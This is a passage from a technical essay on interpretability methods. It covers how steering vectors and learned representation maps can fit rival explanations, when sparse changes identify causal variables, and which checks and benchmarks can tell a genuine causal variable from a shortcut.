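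Another reply suggested that the layers between 8 and 16 turn perpendicular inputs into nearly the same output. Its author added the code vectors on an unrelated prompt about feeding a cat and found that they produced very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. Training had aimed for this similarity, so the main new finding is that it also holds on another prompt. The two explanations are compatible, since layers that respond to only one direction will give the same output for all inputs that match along that direction.

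Jacob G-W also considered that the model might store a common concept such as code redundantly, or that the vectors might be adversarial inputs unlike anything the model normally computes. The vectors' length fits the second idea, though they worked on various prompts. One could check whether any of them is strongly present when the model writes code without steering. Whatever the explanation, being able to produce code doesn't single out one of these directions, just as being able to produce truthful answers didn't single out an attention head.

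Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this problem is general. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each output logit changes with each activation. Adding a steering vector $v$ then changes the logits by about $Jv$. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and no small-scale test of the model's outputs can distinguish $v$ from $v + v_0$. For a single score, such vectors always exist. For all the logits together, they exist only if the rank of $J$ is below the number of activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from how the activations vary, and acknowledge that they haven't shown this to be equivalent.

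Their main experiment is weaker than their argument. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as politeness, and classifiers gave the resulting texts almost the same scores as before. But the original steering vector was still there, so the addition may have been too small to matter. When they added a perpendicular vector as long as the original, the logits changed a lot. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this addition moved the logits slightly further than the steering itself had (118 against 113). So two vectors with similar effects on one trait can differ considerably in their other effects.

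### Maps that fit any algorithm

A whole hypothesis about a network's algorithm can also pass its tests for the wrong reason. DAS only rotates the axes of a representation before it copies a part from one run to another. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replace the rotation with an invertible function $\phi$ that can also bend and stretch the space. They apply $\phi$ to both representations, copy some of the new coordinates from one to the other, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to the result.

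They prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The proof needs four more assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different representations.
- At every layer, some representation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

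The network that adds three numbers shows how this can happen. If it adds the first two numbers first, copying their sum (4 + 5 = 9) from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5 should give 9 + 5 = 14. If it adds the last two first, copying their sum (5 + 6 = 11) should give 1 + 11 = 12. An unrestricted $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. It can keep enough information in the mixed coordinates to identify the expected answer, and $\phi^{-1}$ can turn those coordinates into a representation from which the network outputs that answer. One choice of $\phi$ gives 14 and another gives 12, so both hypotheses pass because $\phi$ does the computation that they attribute to the network.

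Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of name task as the GPT-2 experiments. The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task and the theorem doesn't cover them.

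The maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. This is a useful warning sign, because a map that had found a general variable for word order should not depend on which names appear. Learned maps also don't fit every algorithm in practice. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, their accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map with too little capacity.

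Linear maps gave more plausible results. While the largest Pythia model was being trained, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most complex map scored near 100% throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

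Whether a linear restriction is reasonable depends on whether networks represent variables linearly. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although some features in these models need more than one dimension. A linear search will miss any variable that is represented nonlinearly, but more flexible maps bring back the risk of inventing a variable that the network doesn't represent.

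Linear maps carry some of that risk too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features into a combination that behaves like a hypothesised variable. In one test, the link let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

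### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations also exist without learned maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

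They tested two algorithms by matching each algorithm's intermediate variables to groups of neurons. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. They also started from the network, deleting parts of it and keeping every sub-network that still computed XOR. There were 85 of these, and they could interpret the neurons of each as logical steps in an average of 536 ways.

Fewer than 2% of the networks in the wider experiments had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and groups of neurons. Preferring the sparsest explanation didn't single one out. It's also unclear why one extra neuron should make an explanation false.

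XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of valid explanations fell as tasks were added, up to about four. A language model's inputs are far more varied and may rule out more wrong explanations. But larger hidden layers increased the number of valid explanations. A bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

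Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But minimal edits are supposed to locate a particular variable, so two incompatible locations are a problem. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically. Even if an algorithm and a network agree under every matched intervention, that agreement may not determine which part of the network represents which variable.

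### When sparse changes identify a variable

Small changes do reveal the true variables under certain conditions. These conditions come from causal representation learning, the study of how to recover hidden variables from data such as images.

In the usual setup, an unknown function $g$ maps hidden variables $z$ to an observation $x = g(z)$. Observations alone aren't enough to recover $z$. For example, if $z$ consists of two independent, normally distributed variables with equal variance, rotating them by any angle gives two new variables with the same distribution. A matching change to $g$ then produces the same observations, so we can't distinguish the original pair from the rotated one, however much data we have.

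Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, show that observations before and after a change can settle the matter. Their example is a picture of several balls, where the hidden variables are the balls' coordinates and an agent nudges one ball at a time. Each nudge $k$ adds a fixed but unknown vector $\delta_k$ to $z$, which produces a new picture $\tilde x_k$. A learner sees the pictures but not $z$, $g$ or $\delta_k$. It trains an encoder $f$, together with a guess $\delta'_k$ for every nudge, so that

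$$f(\tilde x_k) = f(x) + \delta'_k$$

Their first theorem guarantees that each variable in the encoder's output is one of the true variables, possibly rescaled, shifted and listed in a different order. It needs these conditions:

- Different values of $z$ always produce different observations, and $g$ is smooth in a strong sense.
- The hidden variables are continuous and can take any combination of values.
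- Every example undergoes the same set of changes, with as many changes as there are hidden variables.
- Each change affects exactly one variable, and together the changes cover all of them.
- The learner knows the number of variables, and its guesses follow the same pattern of one variable per change.

The encoder must also satisfy a smoothness condition. The hidden variables don't have to be independent, which is unusual for results of this kind.

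The two-activation representation from earlier, $h = (s + n,\; n)$, shows how the theorem works. Suppose one change in the world raises $s$ by 2, which changes the representation by $(2, 0)$, and another raises $n$ by 3, which changes it by $(3, 3)$. An encoder that returned the two activations unchanged would fail, because the second change would need the guess $(3, 3)$ and a guess may have only one nonzero entry. The encoder $(h_1 - h_2,\; h_2)$ passes, because its outputs change by $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, and those outputs are $s$ and $n$.

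No other pair of variables would pass, apart from rescaled, shifted or reordered versions of $s$ and $n$. Because the changes are constant shifts that cover every direction, the encoder's output must equal $Az + c$ for some invertible matrix $A$. Raising $s$ by 2 changes that output by twice the first column of $A$, so the first column can have only one nonzero entry. The second column can also have only one, and it must be in a different row because $A$ is invertible. This holds even if $s$ and $n$ are strongly correlated, the case in which covariance-weighted edits mixed them.

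The conclusion depends on the changes being sparse. Suppose one change raises both $s$ and $n$ by 1, and another raises $s$ by 1 and lowers $n$ by 1, but the learner still assumes that each change affects one variable. The encoder $(s + n,\; s - n)$ changes by $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so it fits perfectly. The true variables $(s, n)$ would require guessed changes with two nonzero entries, so the learner rejects them. A preference for sparse explanations therefore finds the right variables when they change one at a time, but otherwise it can find the wrong ones even with a perfect fit.

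If every change affects a block of variables, the learner can separate the blocks but not the variables inside them. For example, if an agent always moves a ball horizontally and vertically at once, the learner can tell the balls apart but can't separate each ball's two coordinates. Overlapping blocks help, because if two blocks share only one variable, the learner can separate that variable from the rest.

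Ahuja and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with up to 20 hidden variables. When every example underwent every change, the average correlation between learned and true variables was 0.99. With 20 variables and only one randomly chosen change per example, it fell to between 0.82 and 0.88. On pictures of two to four balls, moving one coordinate at a time gave a correlation of at least 0.97, even with only one change per picture.

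### Causal minimality

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to image generators. Its principle of causal minimality is that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. "Minimal" here describes a sparse graph of concepts, in which each concept connects to few others, rather than a small edit.

In their model, high-level concepts depend on particular arrangements of lower-level ones. A bicycle, for example, requires wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right places. The central condition is that each lower-level concept is the only component shared by all the concepts in some higher-level set. If knights and horses always appeared together in the data, a model would learn them as a single concept.

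They also assume that the image contains all the information about the concepts, that the probability distributions are smooth, and that lower-level concepts respond in sufficiently different ways to changes in higher-level ones. They prove that if another model generates the same images, and no concept in it has more components than in the true graph, then each of its concepts matches one true concept, up to relabelling and an invertible change of scale. In practice, nobody knows how many components the true concepts have, so an experimenter can't check whether a model is sparse enough for the proof to apply.

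Kong and colleagues tested the approach on the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell, which start from noise and remove it step by step. They trained sparse autoencoders at an early, a middle and a late step, and used a causal discovery algorithm to link the features. In one graph, changing an early feature altered a cat's whole face, while changing a later one altered only its eyes. Switching off the most active feature changed images much more at the early step than at the late one. The graph was hard to interpret when the autoencoder used too many features, and had too little detail to explain the image when it used too few.

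They also used the features to stop Stable Diffusion from producing nudity. Nudity detections fell from 98.7% to 0.66% on one set of prompts designed to provoke it, while image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed. Their method beat the alternatives on two of the four benchmarks and came close on the others.

These are good results for control, but they don't test the theorem directly, because nobody has a list of the true concepts behind real images. A steering vector can also remove a behaviour without matching a single concept, as the 800 code vectors suggest. The pictures of balls, though much simpler, are a stronger test of identification because their true coordinates are known.

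### Changes in the world and edits to a network

The guarantees apply to changes made by the process that generates the data. In the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues, that process changes one variable at a time, and the learner then looks for variables that make those changes simple. In minimal editing, the experimenter chooses a change because it is small and then infers a variable from it. The optimisation does not ensure that the edit changes only one variable.

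In the same two-activation representation, the four changes below compare as follows.

| Change | Effect on $h$ | Effect on $s$ | Effect on $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the world raises $s$ | (2, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| the world raises $n$ | (3, 3) | 0 | +3 |
| shortest edit that raises $s$ by 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |
| edit to the second activation only | (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Changing $n$ in the world changes only one variable but affects both activations. The edit to the second activation changes a single activation, the fewest an edit can change, but it alters both variables. A learner that assumed each of the last two rows changed only one variable would recover the wrong pair of variables.

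The theorem also requires enough different changes to cover every hidden variable. A typical minimal edit is optimised for one target output, so it gives only one direction. Even if that direction changed only one variable, the experimenter would have nothing to compare it with. Repeating the optimisation for many targets would give more directions, but each could still mix variables.

Experimenters can get closer to the theorem's setting by changing inputs instead of optimising edits. For a language model, comparing two sentences that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural is like nudging one ball. If the experimenter treats the model's representation as the observation $x$, a varied enough collection of such pairs could separate the variables in it. But the theorem requires each change to shift the hidden variables by the same amount in every example, and it requires the representation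 to preserve all of those variables. It's hard to know whether either condition holds for ordinary text, where one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence.

Even a perfect match would only identify a variable behind the data. The network may encode that variable without using it, as BERT seemed to do with the starts of phrases. To find out whether the network uses the variable, an experimenter still has to change it inside the network and observe the effect.

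## What tests can tell a causal variable from a shortcut?

An edit can succeed at a site that doesn't store the fact, along a direction the network never uses, or through a pathway that was inactive until the edit. Detecting these failures takes different experiments, so a proposed variable has to pass several tests before researchers can call it causal.

### A sequence of checks

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers study the representation at the last token of a city's name in layer 12 of a language model. They use pairs such as Paris and Tokyo to train a four-dimensional subspace, so that copying its contents from Tokyo's representation into Paris's makes the model complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan". This works for 85% of new pairs, and the researchers claim that the subspace holds only the city's country.

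| Check | Supports the claim | Undermines the claim | Wrong conclusion it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train equally good edits at random sites | they rarely change the country | they work about as well | "success shows where the country is" |
| Copy the whole state at the same site | the country changes about as strongly | little happens | "the model uses the country at this site" |
| Ask about other attributes | the answers stay the same | the language changes too | "the subspace holds one variable" |
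| Ask new questions that depend on the country | the currency changes to match | only the trained question changes | "the edit changed the country, not just the word" |
| Compare with normal states | later neurons stay in their usual ranges | the effect needs unusual activity | "the model normally answers this way" |
| Repeat with new seeds and distance measures | the edits have the same effects | they disagree on untrained questions | "this subspace is the variable" |

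Edits at random sites should use the same number of dimensions, training pairs and search effort as edits at the chosen site, because edits to random attention heads seemed useless to Wang and Veitch until they optimised them. If edits also worked at the same token in layers 11 and 13, that would not count against the claim, because the residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer. If edits worked almost everywhere, their success at the chosen site would no longer be evidence for that site, although it could still encode the country.

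A modestly larger effect from patching the subspace than from patching the whole state may not indicate a problem, since the two cities differ in more than their country. If patching the whole state has almost no effect but patching the subspace changes most answers, training has probably created the effect. Repeating both patches with later attention held fixed would help confirm this.

The questions about other attributes depend on a careful choice of cities. If Paris were in Japan, it isn't obvious whether its language should be Japanese. Zurich and Berlin avoid this problem because both are German-speaking European cities, in different countries with different currencies. Copying the subspace from Berlin into Zurich should change the country to Germany and the currency from francs to euros, and leave the language and continent unchanged. Geneva and Zurich share a country but not a language,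 so copying the subspace between them should change nothing. If Geneva becomes German-speaking, the subspace also encodes language. If the currency doesn't change in the Berlin-to-Zurich test, that is weaker evidence against the subspace, since the model may have memorised each city's currency separately.

Distance from normal states detected planted pathways poorly, so the researchers should also keep later neurons within the ranges they have for real cities in the new country. If the edit then stops working, it relied on abnormal activity. If it still works, it may rely on an abnormal combination of individually normal values.

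As a last check, researchers should retrain the subspace from several random starts and with different lists of cities. If their method also minimises the size of the edit, they should repeat the check using covariance-weighted length. Because later layers ignore some directions, comparing the edits' effects on every question is more informative than comparing only their angles. If the edits from all five runs change the country and currency correctly, but two also change the language, the training question didn't determine the variable, and the researchers shouldn't report one of the three clean runs as if it had.

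A claim that fails a check often needs narrowing rather than abandoning. If editing a subspace changes both country and language, the subspace may still be a real part of how the model represents cities, but it needs a less specific name.

### Benchmarks for causal variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that covers part of this sequence. In its causal-variable track, researchers submit a location in the model and a method for extracting a variable from it. The benchmark copies the variable's value from the model's run on one input into its run on another, then counts how often the model gives the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

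A well-chosen pair of questions can separate two hypotheses with one patch. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is the second of four options labelled A to D, while the right answer to the source question is the fourth of four options labelled Q to T. After the patch, the model should choose D if the patched subspace holds the answer's position, or T if it holds the answer's letter. At the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, DAS scored 93% for the position and 97% for the letter.

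The track also includes the cities from RAVEL. Half of the test questions are about the edited attribute, and half are about an attribute that should stay the same. The table gives the scores for a city's country, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| whole state | 49% (57%) | 47% (53%) |
| selected sparse autoencoder features | 49% (56%) | 50% (57%) |
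| selected individual activations | 53% (65%) | 53% (59%) |
| DAS | 57% (67%) | 58% (64%) |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an edit that changed nothing would get about 50%, as would one that changed every attribute. The edit that changed nothing would be right whenever the answer should stay the same. Even the 67% could come from an edit that changes the country in only 34% of cases and never disturbs anything else. DAS is the best of these methods, but it has not cleanly isolated the country in either model. The whole state's low score here is not a substitute for the whole-state check, which measures only how strongly the country changes.

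The natural hypothesis that models represent the carry in addition did worse. In 17 + 25, adding 7 and 5 carries a one. If a model represents this carry, replacing its value with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues found that all the methods performed at about chance on Gemma-2, while DAS reached 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it nonlinearly.

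A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop then invited researchers to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the causal-variable track, with two versions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the country score to 70% on average and 79% at the best layer, and the more complex version did about as well.

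Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The simpler version did no better than ordinary DAS on the carry, so it evidently can't produce every variable someone asks for. Running both versions on a randomly initialised model would be a more direct test, since the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues scored 100% on such a model.

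### Asking for more than one changed answer

Testing whether an edit produces a whole sequence of correct predictions is stricter than testing whether it changes one answer, because far fewer edits should pass. Liu and Chen used this stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (August 2026). They trained small recurrent networks to predict how two discs move and collide. They then edited a network's 192-number state once, to give one disc a different velocity, and let the network predict the next 12 steps without further help. The edit passed only if the predicted paths matched a simulation with the changed velocity.

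They built the edits from differences between the network's states on matched pairs of trajectories, keeping only the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. A linear formula then computed each edit from the discs' current state and the requested change in velocity. One or two directions were not enough, but four were. They then fixed the procedure and trained three new networks. The edits passed in two of them, both with and without collisions. In the third, the edits worked in only 71% of cases without a collision, which was too few to pass. Random edits of the same size passed in none of the three.

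To find the four directions, Liu and Chen fitted the formula only to separate changes in horizontal or vertical velocity, but the same directions also worked for changes to both at once in about 90% of cases. The country edit would need to succeed on new questions in the same way.

Edits to a disc's position show why even a 12-step test needs controls. These edits passed the basic path test in all three networks used for development, but so did random edits and no edit. The position changes were probably so small that the original path was already close enough to pass.

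Passing the velocity test didn't show that the four directions formed a separate system inside the network. Less than 3% of their measured effect stayed within them after one step. Liu and Chen therefore describe them as a way into the network's dynamics, not as a complete four-number state.

A comparable test for a language model is to require an edit to produce the right probabilities for every token of a response. In October 2026, Im, Oldfield and colleagues ran such a test on descriptions of moral conflicts in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the user suggested that the person describing the conflict was in the wrong. For each pair, they held the model's written response fixed and recorded the model's next-token probabilities at every position under both prompts. They trained a small network to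 edit the residual stream halfway through the model so that the probabilities under one prompt would match those under the other.

In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, these edits removed 47.8% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by KL divergence. When Im and colleagues instead trained the edits to reproduce the other prompt's activations, the representations came closer to their targets, but the edits removed only 20.4% of the difference in output. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, edits trained on activations could make the output match worse than no edit. A representation can therefore be close to a normal target state without producing that state's behaviour.

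An edit trained on outputs can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have, even if the edit has to match thousands of probabilities. So Im and colleagues sensibly used the trained edits only to suggest where to look. The edits pointed to the final question in the prompt and filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Patching the model's own activations at those tokens removed 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across these experiments, the chosen tokens had roughly 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of equally many random ones.

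The trained edits could change every token, so the gap between 47.8% and 19.3% isn't necessarily an artifact of training. But only the 19.3% comes from activations the model produced itself.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

A score such as the 85% in the country example comes from a limited sample, and the researchers may have tried many edits before reporting it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, from July 2026, provides intervals for such scores. The experimenter first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and the score becomes an estimate of an average over that population. If the experimenter fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance and every score lies between 0 and 1, the true average is within

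$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Getting within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs.

This guarantee no longer holds if the experimenter keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. To correct for this, the method can divide the permitted error among all possible stopping points, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ after $n$ runs. These values add up to $\delta$, so the guarantee covers all stopping points at once. After 738 runs, the correction widens the margin from 5 points to 10.9. A second version adapts to how much the scores vary, and in the paper's experiments it reached the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

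The guarantee can also hold when experimenters sample more heavily where they expect failures, if they weight the results to correct for this. Experimenters who test many sites and report the best one also need to correct for the number of sites tested. For example, 32 layers and three tokens give 96 sites, so a simple correction divides the permitted error by 96.

The experimenter may still have chosen the wrong population. The paper simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping half of one layer's units. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, the simplified and original networks agreed in 99.0% of runs. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in 68.9%. A certificate for the 10% test would therefore be little evidence that the networks agree in the 50% test.

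Valid certificates can also support rival explanations. In GPT-2 Small's name task, the method certified that restoring three attention heads recovers at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average, and certified the same for a set of 13 heads. The method also caps the recovery score at 100%, because the guarantee requires scores with fixed limits. This cap would hide the excess effects that DAS often produces, so the experimenter should also report the uncapped effect.

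### Pearl's hierarchy

Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy separates three kinds of question that researchers often run together. For the country subspace, they are:

- **Association.** Do its activations differ between cities in different countries?
- **Intervention.** Does changing it change the model's answers, on average, over the tested cities?
- **Counterfactual.** For this particular prompt about Zurich, would the answer have been "Germany" if the subspace had been different?

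Evidence of one kind doesn't generally answer a question further down the list. *What's your Use Case?* sorted claims about language models this way in 2023. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the hierarchy to set out which claims common experiments support. Patching can show that a change is enough to shift the answers on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the patched part is necessary, or that no other part could do the same. Steering can show that a direction gives control over a behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction to represent the concept.

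In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Joshi's team judged a claim's strength partly by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure measures how researchers word their findings, not how often the findings are wrong.

They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about activations. A network's computation gives the same result every time it runs on the same input, so an experimenter can rerun the Zurich prompt with different activations and see what the answer would have been. Claims about variables are harder to verify. "If the model had represented Zurich as German" describes a particular change to the activations only if the experimenter already knows how to change the country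 and nothing else. The comparisons between Zurich, Berlin and Geneva are attempts to learn how to do that.

### When control is enough

Many people who edit models don't need to know how the models normally work. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic approach that Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for in 2025, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal and judge methods by whether they succeed at those tasks. On this view, an engineer correcting an outdated fact still needs to check whether the edit changes other answers and whether it works on questions that weren't used to find it. The engineer can skip testing whether random sites would have worked equally well or whether another seed would have found a different direction.

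Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working when the data changed. An engineer can answer much of this objection by testing the edit directly on the new data, without making any claim about mechanism. But some safety measures have to work in situations nobody can test in advance. For those, knowing which pathway the edit uses might help predict where it will fail.

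The purpose also determines how precisely someone needs to identify the variable. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only a subspace that contains a group of related concepts, while knowledge editing needs the individual variables. A subspace that mixes country with language could be enough to make a model talk more about Germany, but it would work poorly for editing the model to place Geneva in Germany while keeping its residents French-speaking.
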